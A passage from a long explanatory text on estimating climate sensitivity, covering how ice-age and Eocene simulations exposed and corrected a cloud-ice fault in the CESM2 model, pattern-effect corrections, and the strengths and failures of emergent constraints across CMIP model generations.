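A larger climate change, such as the ice age, can help distinguish the two models in the earlier example, which both matched past warming. One had a λ of 1.5 and weak cooling from industrial aerosols, while the other had a λ of 1.0 and strong aerosol cooling. There were no industrial aerosols during the ice age, so differences in aerosol cooling could not offset the difference in λ. A common estimate of the total forcing at the glacial maximum is −8.4 watts per square metre, with about −2.3 from lower carbon dioxide and the rest from ice sheets, vegetation, dust and other gases. At equilibrium T equals F/λ, so the first model would cool by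 5.6°C and the second by 8.4°C. Proxies that indicate about 6°C of cooling would favour the first, less sensitive model, provided that the forcing is right and that λ is the same in a cold climate as in a warm one.

### How the ice age exposed a fault in CESM2

The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2), from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), has an ECS above 5°C, compared with 2 to 4°C in earlier versions. CESM2 reproduced the total warming of the twentieth century and matched recent observations better than its predecessor, CESM1, on many measures. Its clouds over the Southern Ocean contained a more realistic amount of liquid water. Short forecasts had supported a similar change in the Met Office's high-sensitivity model.

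Researchers then ran CESM2 under the conditions of the Last Glacial Maximum. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reports that the simulated climate cooled by more than 11°C, compared with 4.6 to 6.8°C estimated from proxies. CESM1 had produced much less cooling. The paper concludes that CESM2's high sensitivity is incompatible with the glacial evidence.

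In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2*, Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by replacing CESM2's new cloud formulas with older ones, one set at a time. They ran each version for 100 simulated years under glacial conditions and separately estimated its ECS with a simplified ocean. They used a coarser grid to reduce computation. After 100 years, the standard model had cooled by 9.0°C and was still cooling.

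| Version of CESM2 | Glacial cooling after 100 years | ECS with a simplified ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0°C | 6.1°C |
| Older turbulence formulas | 8.9°C | 6.2°C |
| Older formulas for droplets and ice crystals | 6.3°C | 4.3°C |
| Older formulas for how ice forms | 5.9°C | 3.8°C |
| All older cloud formulas | 6.3°C | 3.7°C |
| New formulas, limit on ice number removed | 6.8°C | 5.0°C |
| New formulas, limit removed and shorter time step | 6.4°C | 4.0°C |

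The excess cooling came from the treatment of ice and droplets. The team did not want to go back to the older formulas, which had a weaker basis in physics, so they looked for mistakes in the new ones. They found a limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud. Programmers had written it for an earlier scheme and had not updated it when they added new ways for ice to form. The new processes could therefore add to the mass of ice but not the number of particles, so the crystals grew too large and fell out of the clouds too quickly.

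Clouds with too little ice make a model too sensitive, because less ice is available to turn into liquid and brighten the clouds as the climate warms. Removing the limit increased the ice and reduced the glacial cooling, but it also gave some northern clouds about ten times as many ice particles as observed. The remaining problem was that the model updated its droplets and crystals every 600 seconds, which was too long a time step for such fast processes. With steps of 75 seconds, the particle numbers fell to more realistic values, and shortening the steps further made little difference.

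*Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) reports that the corrected model, PaleoCalibr, needed one line of new code, one changed parameter and some minor tuning. It cooled by 6.7°C over 500 simulated years of glacial conditions. Its equilibrium climate sensitivity was 3.9°C, compared with 5.3°C for the standard model by the same method.

PaleoCalibr matched the warming since 1850 about as well as the standard CESM2 did, because the correction also weakened the cooling that aerosols cause through clouds, from 1.7 to 1.3 watts per square metre. In the standard CESM2, too much greenhouse warming and too much aerosol cooling had probably offset each other, though not perfectly throughout the century. Development slides from CESM (2025) show that the model warmed too little over land for much of the twentieth century.

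The fault would also have been hard to notice in a short simulation of warming. When the team suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide in both versions, the first 20 years implied an ECS of 3.4°C for the standard model and 3.2°C for the corrected one. The large difference appeared only over the full 150 years.

There are good reasons to accept the correction. The limit on ice number was inconsistent with the formulas around it, regardless of how cold the ice age was, and shorter time steps normally make a calculation more accurate. But the team looked for errors that made the model too sensitive, and may have missed errors that made it less sensitive. They also left changing vegetation out of the glacial run, because it added more than 1°C of cooling and they did not know whether that was realistic. Including it would have made PaleoCalibr too cold. The corrected model still has faults. *Perturbing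 parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (2023) found that the correction reduced the total cloud feedback but left an unusually large feedback from the rising height of high clouds.

### A harder test in the Eocene

PaleoCalibr's improved match with the glacial maximum was no longer an out-of-sample test, because the team had used that period to find and correct the fault. The early Eocene was still out of sample, and the standard model, CESM2, simulated it badly. Zhu, Poulsen and Otto-Bliesner (2024), in *Modeling Past Hothouse Climates as a Means for Assessing Earth System Models*, put the global temperature at 28.3°C, give or take 2.5°C, with carbon dioxide at about four to nine times the preindustrial level. CESM2 reached 32.5°C with only three times that level. At four times, it produced runaway warming, in which each further degree increased the net energy coming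 in, until the model crashed. The researchers attribute this to faults in the model, since the geological record shows no runaway even during a warmer episode shortly before the early Eocene peak.

PaleoCalibr did better than CESM2, but Zhu judged the result "not good enough". The team first suspected the radiation formulas, whose stored tables did not cover such high temperatures. Replacing them did not prevent the runaway. The team then tried older cloud formulas again, and this time the turbulence formulas mattered most. The new turbulence formulas seemed to dry out low clouds too quickly as the surface warmed, leaving fewer clouds to reflect sunlight. Increasing one damping constant by 20 per cent stabilised the model.

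With both this change and the earlier correction, the model matched the global temperature of the Eocene and the glacial maximum, and its ECS fell to 3.0°C. An earlier version, which matched the glacial maximum and the twentieth century but not the Eocene, had an ECS about 1°C higher.

The two periods tested different parts of the model. Turbulence formulas made almost no difference to the glacial cooling. Clouds that mix ice and liquid, which are much scarcer in a hothouse climate, had less influence on the Eocene. At the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide, Eocene simulations with different cloud formulas differed by less than 2°C, so more tests near present conditions would probably not have revealed the problem.

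Matching the Eocene does not determine present-day ECS precisely either. Zhu, Poulsen and Tierney (2019), in *Simulation of Eocene extreme warmth and high climate sensitivity through cloud feedbacks*, had already reproduced the Eocene's warmth with a version of CESM1. In the University of Michigan's *Study of ancient climate suggests future warming could accelerate*, Jessica Tierney said the model matched the evidence "out of the box", without deliberate adjustments. CESM1's present-day ECS is 4.2°C, while that of the CESM2 version tuned to both periods is 3.0°C. Both can match the Eocene because ECS rises as the climate warms, at a rate that differs between models.

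Using both periods for calibration improved the model, but neither period can now test it independently. A team can keep one independent test by calibrating to one cold and one warm period and not using another, such as the Pliocene, until the model is finished.

NCAR now simulates the Last Glacial Maximum while it is still developing CESM3, the next version of its climate model. In *CESM3 and Paleoclimate Working Group*, Zhu (2025) reported that the ice age was much warmer in CESM3 than in CESM2 and judged the warmer result very likely realistic. A later run, described in *Simulating Past Climates with CESM3-MOM6* (Zhu, 2025), also had an Atlantic overturning circulation about 1 km shallower and 40 per cent weaker than under preindustrial conditions, in line with one recent reconstruction. These results count as new evidence if the developers did not adjust the model to produce them.

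### What happens across many models

In *Paleoclimate data provide constraints on climate models' large-scale response*, Lunt, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2024) compared a generation of models with the IPCC's temperature estimates for the three periods. The average across models fell within the observed range for all three, although the periods span about 20°C. But 78 per cent of individual models fell outside the range for the glacial maximum, 65 per cent for the Pliocene and 29 per cent for the Eocene.

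The average of several models can be accurate even when most of the models are not. If one model simulates 3°C of cooling at the glacial maximum and another simulates 9°C, their average is a realistic 6°C. An accurate average is evidence that the models do not all err in the same direction, but it is no reason to trust a particular model. The lower failure rate for the Eocene does not show that models simulate it better, because its temperature is uncertain by several degrees and a wider range of simulated temperatures therefore counts as a match.

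The ancient climates were most useful for identifying extreme models. Models with an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C tended to simulate too much change in the past periods, and those below 2°C simulated too little. Both kinds could match the warming since 1850, and the low-sensitivity models could also match the warming since 1975. Lunt and colleagues suggest that ancient climates may expose these models better because the simulations are close to equilibrium, whereas the oceans have not yet fully responded to recent forcing. Uncertainty about the effects of industrial aerosols may also make the modern record a weaker test.

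The test is much less decisive for models with moderate sensitivities. Zhu and colleagues found no correlation between present-day ECS and simulated Eocene temperature among models outside the CESM family. Models differ in how they respond to ice sheets, vegetation and geography as well as to carbon dioxide, and in how their feedbacks change with temperature. A model can therefore get Eocene temperatures wrong for reasons that matter little for the next century.

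The sample is also small and possibly biased. CESM2 was the only model to simulate all three ancient periods as well as the two modern ones. As of the end of 2022, every other model of its generation that had completed a simulation of the glacial maximum had a sensitivity between 2.1 and 3.6°C. Several centres with more sensitive models had delayed or dropped their glacial runs because they had difficulty running the models. That difficulty would be further evidence against high sensitivity if the models became unstable in the cold, but not if the centres merely had trouble setting up ice sheets and new coastlines.

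Models also agree less well with proxies on where the warming occurred. High latitudes warmed more than the tropics in both warm periods. For the Pliocene, proxies indicate that the extra warming of high-latitude seas was 1.7°C, while the models averaged 0.8°C. For the Eocene, proxies indicate 12°C, and no model exceeded 7°C. But when Lunt and colleagues left out the southwest Pacific, where the proxies may be biased towards warmth, the Eocene proxy estimate fell from 12 to 4°C, so a few doubtful sites can make the models look much worse than they are.

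### Uncertain forcings and changing feedbacks

Estimates of past global temperature are also uncertain. The IPCC's range for the glacial cooling is 5 to 7°C, but one recent reconstruction centres on 4.5°C. If models were tested against the lower figure, some would go from failing to passing and others the reverse.

For the Eocene, the carbon dioxide level is the larger source of uncertainty. Boron measurements put it between 1,170 and 2,490 parts per million, which is 2.0 to 3.1 doublings of the preindustrial level. If carbon dioxide caused 10°C of the warming, each doubling produced between 3.2 and 4.9°C. Dividing the warming equally among the doublings is a simplification, because in the CESM1 model ECS rises from 4.2 to 9.6°C as the background climate warms from about 18 to 30°C.

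The carbon dioxide forcing during the ice age is well known, but the other forcings are not. Of the −8.4 watts per square metre in the earlier example, ice sheets contribute about 3.2, vegetation 1.1 and dust 1.0. The combined standard uncertainty for all forcings except carbon dioxide is 2 watts per square metre. With a cooling of 6°C, that uncertainty alone would allow an ECS from about 2.3 to 3.7°C.

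Feedbacks may also differ between cold and warm climates. *Using the past to constrain the future* (2012) noted that feedbacks at the glacial maximum were stronger than under doubled carbon dioxide in some models and weaker in others, largely because of clouds. Researchers can account for this difference by running the same model in both climates, judging it by the ancient run, and taking ECS from the run with doubled carbon dioxide. The model then calculates how its feedbacks change. The CESM2 studies used this approach. An estimate of ECS taken directly from ancient temperatures and forcings needs an explicit correction for this difference.

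### The pattern effect

Two climates with the same average warming can lose different amounts of heat to space if the warming is in different places. In the tropical western Pacific, where the water is very warm, rising air carries extra heat high into the atmosphere, and much of it escapes to space. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, warming tends to thin the low clouds that reflect sunlight, so the ocean absorbs more heat. Feedbacks therefore depend on where the warming occurs, which is called the pattern effect.

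One half of a hypothetical planet sheds 2.0 watts per square metre for each degree of local warming, and the other half sheds 0.5. If both halves warm by 1°C, the planet sheds an average of 1.25 watts per square metre. If the first half warms by 0.5°C and the second by 1.5°C, the average warming is still 1°C, but the planet sheds only 0.88. With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre, these values of λ would give an ECS of 3.2°C and 4.6°C respectively.

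The Pacific has recently warmed more in the west than in the east, a pattern that helps the Earth lose heat to space efficiently. If the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean eventually catch up, as models project, the climate will become more sensitive than it has been since 1850. This possibility is another reason why the historical record is weak evidence against a high ECS.

At the glacial maximum, ice sheets strongly cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic by reflecting sunlight and altering the winds. Low clouds increased there and reflected more sunlight, which added to the cooling. Doubling carbon dioxide today would not produce the reverse of this cooling pattern, so the glacial value of λ cannot be applied directly to future warming.

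Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, measured the difference in four steps:

1. They took four reconstructions of glacial sea surface temperatures, each of which combined proxies with model simulations to fill the gaps.
2. They gave these temperatures and the matching sea ice to models of the atmosphere alone, kept every forcing at modern levels, and calculated how much the planet's energy balance changed per degree of cooling.
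3. They repeated this with the pattern of ocean warming that six long climate simulations produced after carbon dioxide doubled.
4. They subtracted one feedback from the other.

Averaged across the models and reconstructions, the planet shed about 0.37 watts per square metre more for each degree under doubled carbon dioxide than at the glacial maximum. The corrected estimate is therefore:

ECS = forcing from doubled carbon dioxide / (glacial λ + 0.37)

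A forcing of −8.4 and a cooling of 6°C give a glacial λ of 1.4, which would make ECS 4/1.4, or about 2.9°C. The correction raises λ to 1.77, which lowers ECS to 4/1.77, or about 2.3°C.

With uncertainties included, Cooper and colleagues estimated a median climate sensitivity of 2.4°C from the glacial evidence alone (66 per cent range 1.7 to 3.5°C). Earlier assessments had adjusted in the opposite direction because they assumed that cold climates are less sensitive. To check this, the team scaled both temperature patterns down to the same small average change, which removed most of the influence of global temperature, and found that the difference in patterns had the larger effect. Combining their result with other evidence gave a median of 2.9°C (2.4 to 3.5°C), or 3.1°C (2.6 to 3.9°C) with a different starting assumption about which sensitivities are plausible.

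Tierney, King and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pliocene warmth and patterns of climate change inferred from paleoclimate data assimilation* that the mid-Pliocene was 4.1°C warmer than preindustrial times. Recent reconstructions are generally about 1°C warmer than earlier ones. More warming from about the same carbon dioxide would imply a higher equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) if carbon dioxide were the only cause, but the Pliocene also had less ice, different vegetation and different coastlines. To isolate the effect of these changes, Dvorak (2025) ran the climate model CESM2 with Pliocene land and ice but preindustrial greenhouse gases.

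*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour, Hakim et al., 2026) corrects for the pattern effect in both periods. It finds that Pliocene ice sheets, mountains and vegetation changed the pattern of ocean warming, which strengthened cloud feedbacks, so the climate was more sensitive to Pliocene forcing than it is to carbon dioxide today. Correcting for this lowered the estimate again. The paper's median for present-day sensitivity is 2.8°C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.4 to 3.4°C and a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0°C.

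These corrections make estimates from ancient climates depend more on climate models. Proxies help to show where the ocean warmed or cooled, but no proxy measures how much heat the planet shed as a result, so that estimate comes from the atmospheric models. One of the five atmospheric models in the 2024 study was the standard atmosphere of CESM2, whose clouds had failed the glacial test. But all five gave a correction in the same direction, and they belong to climate models with sensitivities from about 3.0 to 5.5°C. The direction therefore does not seem to depend on one model's clouds.

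The reconstructed ocean patterns are also uncertain, because proxies are sparse outside the tropics and the Northern Hemisphere. In one set of alternative reconstructions, large parts of the Southern Ocean were warmer during the ice age than in preindustrial times. When Cooper and colleagues used that set in one of their models, the correction changed sign, which would raise the ECS estimate instead of lowering it. They consider such warmth unlikely, since ocean proxies and evidence of more extensive Antarctic sea ice both point to a colder Southern Ocean.

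## Can a relation across models turn a present-day measurement into a limit on future change?

Tests against recent warming and ancient climates can rule out extreme models, but the models that pass still disagree about the future. Researchers can use that disagreement to find an emergent constraint, which is a correlation across models between something measurable today and a future change. They then use the real measurement to narrow the range of that change. They call the relation emergent because it appears only when they compare many models.

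### How the method works

Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, a review of the field, describe the usual procedure:

1. Modelling centres run the same experiments with many models. From each model, researchers take an observable x, such as how much temperature varies from year to year, and a future response y, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS).
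2. They plot each model as a point and fit a line, y = a + bx + ε, where ε is a model's distance from the line.
3. They measure x in the real world and read the corresponding y off the line.

Two uncertainties carry over into the answer. The measurement of x has an error σx, and the models scatter around the line by σε. If the two are independent:

variance of y = b²σx² + σε²

With b = 2, σx = 0.1 and σε = 0.4, the variance is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. If a is 1 and the measured x is 1.0, the estimate is 3.0 ± 0.45. Without the measurement, the uncertainty would be the standard deviation of the models' own projections. If their values of x have a standard deviation of 0.4, this is √(4 × 0.16 + 0.16), or 0.89, so the constraint halves the uncertainty. A perfect measurement would only reduce the uncertainty to 0.40, because the models' scatter around the relation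 would remain.

More generally, a perfect measurement leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of the original spread, where r is the correlation between x and y across the models. That fraction is 44 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and 80 per cent for a correlation of 0.6. The formula also treats a and b as known, although researchers estimate them from a few dozen models at most. Fuller calculations include the added uncertainty from those estimates.

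The method only works if the models disagree about the present-day quantity x by much more than the measurement error, which means most of them must be wrong about x.

Weather forecasters have long used a similar technique called model output statistics. They fit a relation between a model's past forecasts and the temperatures that a weather station later recorded, then use that relation to correct the next forecast. Emergent constraints differ because researchers fit the relation to future changes simulated by models, not to recorded outcomes.

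Applying the models' line to the Earth therefore assumes that the real Earth behaves like another draw from the same set of models, which no measurement of x can test. In *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, Williamson and Sansom (2019) distinguish two versions of this assumption. The strong version treats the Earth as an independent random draw from the distribution that produced the models. The weaker version, exchangeability, says only that if the Earth and a model had the same x, we would have the same expectations for the Earth's y as for the model's. They consider even the weaker version hard to defend, because it fails if anyone can name a process that affects y and is missing from every model.

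In an example from the 2020 review, many models underestimate how much rain evaporates directly from leaves, and a modeller may compensate by making plants release too much water from the soil. If x is the water that plants release, the line fitted across the models includes that compensation, so inserting the correct measurement gives the wrong y, however precisely x is measured.

### Snow in spring and snow in a warmer world

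Alex Hall and Xin Qu published the best-established emergent constraint in 2006. Snow reflects sunlight, so when warming melts it, the darker ground absorbs more heat and warms further. Models differ almost threefold in the strength of this feedback under climate change. But snow also retreats every spring, and satellites can measure how much less sunlight the land then reflects. Hall and Qu used the strength of the feedback in spring as x and its strength under climate change as y, and found a strong linear relation across models. Williamson and colleagues show that the relation holds in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6.

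The review also explains when a seasonal change can stand in for a long-term one. Take a quantity that returns to equilibrium with time constant τ, and drive it with a regular cycle of angular frequency ω. Its long-term sensitivity is then:

sensitivity = (size of the response / size of the driver) × √(1 + ω²τ²)

For the seasons, ω is 2π per year. If snow cover adjusts in about 18 days, τ is 0.05 years and the square root is 1.05, so the seasonal ratio is almost equal to the long-term sensitivity. For something that takes ten years to adjust, the square root is about 63, so the seasonal response would be tiny, and converting it to the long-term sensitivity would require knowing τ accurately for every model and for the Earth.

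*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) lists other constraints based on seasonal changes, including changes in clouds and in atmospheric carbon dioxide. All of them depend on the assumption that the processes behind the seasonal changes also determine the response to long-term warming.

Even a good seasonal stand-in for long-term change has limits. Chad Thackeray and Hall found a similar relation for Arctic sea ice in 2019, but it breaks down in the second half of this century, when most models have no summer ice left. The snow constraint also covers only one feedback, which affects warming over northern land, and does little to constrain clouds, the main source of the spread in ECS across models. And although satellites can measure the seasonal snow feedback, the review found that its spread across models has not meaningfully narrowed since 2006.

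### Estimating climate sensitivity from temperature fluctuations

In 2018 Peter Cox, Chris Huntingford and Mark Williamson proposed a constraint on ECS itself. They started from the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, the link between fluctuations and response that also supports the seamless argument. Their simple model treats the climate as one box with heat capacity C:

C × (rate of change of T) = Q − λT

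Here Q is random forcing from the weather, with standard deviation σQ, and λ is again the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. The model makes two predictions about the yearly global temperature, one for its variance and one for the correlation α between one year and the next:

σT² = σQ² / (2λC)

α = e^(−λ/C)

Neither is enough to find λ, because C is also unknown. But −ln α equals λ/C, so dividing the variance by −ln α removes C. Taking the square root gives a quantity that the authors called Ψ:

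Ψ = σT / √(−ln α) = σQ / (√2 × λ)

Since ECS is F/λ, where F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

ECS = √2 × (F/σQ) × Ψ

If F and σQ are about the same in every model, ECS is proportional to Ψ, which can be calculated from a temperature record. Cox and his co-authors calculated Ψ for 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre, over 1880–2016. They used 55-year windows and removed the linear trend from each to separate the fluctuations from the warming. Across the models, the correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77.

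Williamson and Sansom refitted the line and obtained ECS = 1.23 + 12.06Ψ, with a scatter of 0.59°C. The observed Ψ is 0.13 ± 0.016, so the estimate is 2.8°C. The measurement error contributes 12.06 × 0.016, or 0.19°C, and combining it with the scatter gives a spread of 0.62°C. This closely matches the published 2.8 ± 0.6°C, a 66 per cent range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The IPCC's likely range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5°C.

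The theory predicts a line through zero, but the fitted line crosses the axis at 1.23°C. Cox and colleagues used the theory as a reason to expect a relation and fitted the line to the models' results.

### Criticism, reply and a new round of models

Critics questioned two of the assumptions. Some objected that a single box describes the climate badly over long periods because it leaves out the deep ocean, which responds slowly. Others showed that removing a linear trend does not remove all the effects of volcanoes, greenhouse gases and other external influences. Better methods of removing these effects weakened the relation slightly, as did including more models.

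In reply to the first objection, Cox and colleagues argued that Ψ mostly reflects processes lasting a few years, which a one-box model captures well, and that more realistic models with a deep ocean give nearly the same relation. They conceded the second point but argued that the remaining external influences help. If every model includes the same volcanic eruption, the more sensitive models respond more strongly, which also gives them a higher Ψ.

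The second reply weakens the original argument, because part of the relation then comes from external forcing rather than the random fluctuations that the theory describes. The reply also requires the models to experience similar forcing. In earlier rounds, more sensitive models tended to have stronger aerosol cooling, although removing trends reduces the effect of such slow differences.

*Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) used data for 1880–2005 and found a correlation of 0.66 in 15 CMIP5 models but only 0.31 in 33 CMIP6 models. All three of the original authors took part in the study. Even a perfect measurement would leave 75 per cent of the spread in ECS at a correlation of 0.66, and 95 per cent at 0.31. The result also depended on which run represented each model. In 1,000 random selections of runs, the CMIP5 correlation ranged from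 0.14 to 0.82, and the CMIP6 correlation averaged 0.18.

The team traced the failure to the assumption that σQ is unrelated to ECS. The correlation between them was −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6, where more sensitive models tended to have weaker random forcing. For example, the temperature fluctuations of a model with λ = 1.2 and σQ = 0.6 and a model with λ = 0.8 and σQ = 0.4 give the same Ψ, 0.35, but with F at 4, the models' sensitivities are 3.3 and 5.0°C.

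Dividing Ψ by σQ restored a strong relation in both rounds, which the team took as support for the theory. But they calculated σQ from σT, λ and C, and λ also largely determines ECS. The division cancels σT, the size of the temperature fluctuations, but the new predictor contains λ, so some correlation with ECS is built in. The new relation also gives no new estimate for the Earth, because nobody has found a good way to observe σQ.

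Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, tried adding a second measure. They fitted a simple equation to each model's historical temperatures and used it to estimate R, the warming 55 years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. They then tested whether models with a higher R than predicted from Ψ also had a higher ECS than predicted from Ψ. The correlation was 0.15 in 18 CMIP5 models but 0.59 in 23 CMIP6 models.

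For the Earth, Ψ alone gives an ECS of 3.18°C in CMIP6. The observed R is 2.57°C, which is 0.20°C below the 2.77°C expected from Ψ, and each degree of difference in R changes ECS by 0.90°C. The corrected estimate is therefore 3.18 − 0.90 × 0.20, or 3.0°C, with a 66 per cent range of 2.2 to 3.8°C, which is wider than the 2018 range.

There are two reasons for caution. Zhao and Zhang assumed the same historical forcing for every model, so a model with unusually strong aerosol cooling would seem to respond too weakly to carbon dioxide. They also introduced R after Ψ was known to have failed in CMIP6, so a fair test of R and Ψ as a pair would need models from a later round.

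### Searching until something correlates

Cox and his co-authors had a theory before they looked at the models. Researchers can instead search the models' output for correlations, but Peter Caldwell and colleagues warned in 2014 that such searches would find many by chance. A hundred unrelated variables form 4,950 pairs, and about 50 of those pairs would pass a significance test at the 1 per cent level.

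Williamson and Sansom used random numbers to show that a search through many model outputs can find strong correlations by chance. They created 43 imaginary models with 10,000 unrelated outputs each, and the strongest correlation between any two outputs was usually between 0.7 and 0.85. The correlation of 0.77 that Cox and colleagues found would not stand out in such a search, so its credibility depended on the theory behind it. Real models also have many outputs, though these are not random, and researchers seldom publish the relations that failed.

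Some correlations that are not due to chance may also mislead. Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, studied relations in which one variable's response to a forcing predicts another variable's response to the same forcing. In general, the prediction needs the predictor's whole history:

y(t) = sum over past times s of G(s) × x(t − s)

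G describes how strongly y depends on the value of x a time s earlier. The usual straight-line relation is the special case in which this memory is short compared with the period over which researchers average the data. For some pairs, the exact calculation would also need future values of x, so no constraint can exist unless averaging over longer periods removes that need. The relation can also work in only one direction. For example, rainfall might predict temperature but not the reverse.

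Ragone and Lucarini point out that a variable meeting these conditions closely tracks the forcing, so it will predict almost any other variable that responds to the forcing. They suggest this may be why researchers have found so many constraints with no obvious physical link between x and y.

In 2018 Caldwell and colleagues examined published constraints on ECS and found that several had no plausible mechanism. Many were also closely related, so they are not independent evidence. Differences in how clouds reflect sunlight cause so much of the models' disagreement about ECS that almost anything correlated with those differences is also correlated with ECS. Caldwell's team also tested five constraints from older rounds on CMIP5, and Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) report that only one passed.

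### Same models, different answers

The table shows five constraints on ECS. Williamson and Sansom calculated the ranges from CMIP5 models, assuming that the Earth behaves like another model. The last column follows the 2020 review, which drew on the CMIP6 tests by Schlund and colleagues.

| Present-day observable | 66 per cent range for ECS | Relation in CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere over tropical oceans | 3.6–5.0°C | Still significant |
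| Change in sunlight reflected by subtropical low clouds as temperature varies | 3.1–4.3°C | Still significant |
| Change in low cloud between seasons | 2.5–4.3°C | Still significant |
| False second band of tropical rain | 2.7–4.1°C | Unclear |
| Temperature fluctuations (Ψ) | 2.2–3.4°C | Unclear |

The first and last ranges do not overlap, although both come from the same round of models. A 66 per cent range should exclude the true value about a third of the time, so a disagreement like this is possible even if both calculations are sound. But a reader who saw only one of the ranges would be much more confident than the evidence supports. Williamson and Sansom warn against averaging such ranges, because the calculations make contradictory assumptions about the models.

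Remaining statistically significant in a new generation of models is a weak test of a constraint. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund and colleagues tested 11 published constraints on the newer CMIP6 models. Most predicted equilibrium climate sensitivity less well than in CMIP5, and they generally gave higher estimates of it. Even the constraints that remained significant had much weaker correlations.

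A likely reason is that the disagreement between models now comes from clouds in different places. In CMIP5, most of the uncertainty in cloud feedbacks came from the subtropics. In CMIP6, the highest sensitivities came mainly from clouds over the Southern Ocean. *Do Cloud-Based Emergent Constraints on Climate Sensitivity Fail in CMIP6?* (Lutsko, 2020) suggests that CMIP6 may contain two kinds of high-sensitivity model, one driven by subtropical clouds and the other by Southern Ocean clouds. An observable that measures subtropical clouds can identify only the first kind.

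In the earlier worked example, differences in x contributed a spread of 0.8 to y and everything else contributed 0.4, giving a correlation of 0.89. If models begin to differ in how they treat other clouds, and everything else then contributes 1.2, the correlation falls to 0.55 and the constrained spread grows from 0.45 to about 1.2, even though the effect of x on y is unchanged. The first range was narrow because the older models happened to treat the other clouds alike, not because anyone knew how those clouds behave.

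Schlund and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) as a constraint on the process it targets. A measurement of subtropical clouds can narrow estimates of the subtropical cloud feedback, but ECS also depends on other clouds, water vapour, ice and snow.

### Simplifications that every model shares

New models exposed the cloud problem because they differed from earlier ones, but a new round of models can't expose a simplification that they all share. In 2021 Benjamin Sanderson and colleagues warned about this kind of shared structural error, which can make a relation across models look stronger than it is.

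Suppose every model represents soil as a single store of carbon and differs only in k, the amount of carbon the soil loses per degree of warming. If the loss in a warm year is k and the long-term loss is 10k, the two are perfectly correlated across models. Real soil might contain a small store that responds quickly, with constant k₁, and a large one that responds slowly, with constant k₂, so that the long-term loss is 2k₁ + 8k₂. Researchers who measured k₁ = 1 in warm years would predict a long-term loss of exactly 10, but the true loss would be 6 if k₂ is 0.5 and 18 if k₂ is 2. The perfect correlation comes from the models' shared simplification, and including a model with two stores would probably have weakened the correlation.

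Constraints based on recent warming may have this kind of problem. Several teams have used recent warming as x and the transient climate response (TCR) as y. The mechanism is plausible, since models that respond strongly to greenhouse gases should already have warmed more. The constrained TCR estimates are also similar across rounds, at 1.67°C in CMIP5 and 1.60 to 1.68°C in CMIP6, compared with an unconstrained CMIP6 median of 1.95°C.

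But most models in both rounds fail to reproduce the recent pattern of warming in the Pacific, which has probably slowed global warming. If that pattern is temporary, the Earth has warmed less so far than a model with the same TCR would have. The Earth's x is then too low for the models' line, which makes the estimate of TCR too low as well. Agreement between the rounds doesn't rule out this error, because both have the same fault.

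### What a mechanism and new models can do

The most common advice is to state a physical mechanism before looking for the correlation. In the case of Ψ, the relation still weakened, but the theory had made the assumptions explicit, so the researchers could find the one that had failed. Researchers have no comparable way to diagnose a correlation found by searching.

By contrast, one constraint from 2008 has remained significant in CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, although nobody has a convincing explanation for it. It compares cloud cover in the tropics with cloud cover in the southern middle latitudes. It may reflect a real but unidentified process, or a feature that the models have inherited from one another.

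According to the 2020 review, the ECS constraints that best combine a plausible mechanism with success in new models are based on how subtropical low clouds respond to sea temperature (the second and third in the table). However, the satellite record of low clouds is still short. The constraint based on mixing, which gives the highest ECS, did worse. When researchers varied the formulas within single models, the relation appeared only with certain ways of representing convection.

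A mechanism can also mislead, because researchers can try several simple theories and report the one that fits. Williamson and colleagues add that a simple theory may resemble the simplified formulas inside climate models more closely than it resembles the real process. The theory and the models would then agree because they share similar simplifications, whether or not the real climate behaves that way.

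Testing on new rounds works best when the new models differ from the old, but modelling centres reuse much of their code. A successful constraint could also make later tests harder. If modellers adjust their models to match the constrained value of y, the next round will agree with that value whether or not it is right. The models would also differ less from one another, leaving less of a relation to test. The review had reported no cases of this by 2020.

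New work continues to contradict older constraints. Earlier studies had related future changes in the northern jet stream to how models respond to the loss of sea ice. At a 2026 conference that CMIP summarised, Michael Sigmond instead related them to present-day winds between the jet stream and the polar vortex, which is higher in the atmosphere. Models simulate those winds without much bias, so Sigmond reasoned that their projections of the jet are probably not biased, which contradicts the earlier studies. Both approaches have a proposed mechanism, so having one is not enough to show which is right.

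### Allowing for a gap between models and the Earth

Statistical methods can drop the assumption that the Earth is another model. Williamson and Sansom give the Earth its own line and its own scatter. The line's slope and intercept resemble the models' but may differ from them. Researchers must state how confident they are that the relation holds in reality. A confidence of 66 per cent, for example, leaves a 17 per cent chance that the real slope has the opposite sign from the models' slope. The table shows the results for Ψ.

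| Confidence that the relation holds in reality | 66 per cent range for ECS | 90 per cent range for ECS |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 2.19–3.43°C | 1.59–4.04°C |
| 90 per cent | 2.09–3.53°C | 1.36–4.28°C |
| 66 per cent | 1.81–3.79°C | 0.81–4.75°C |
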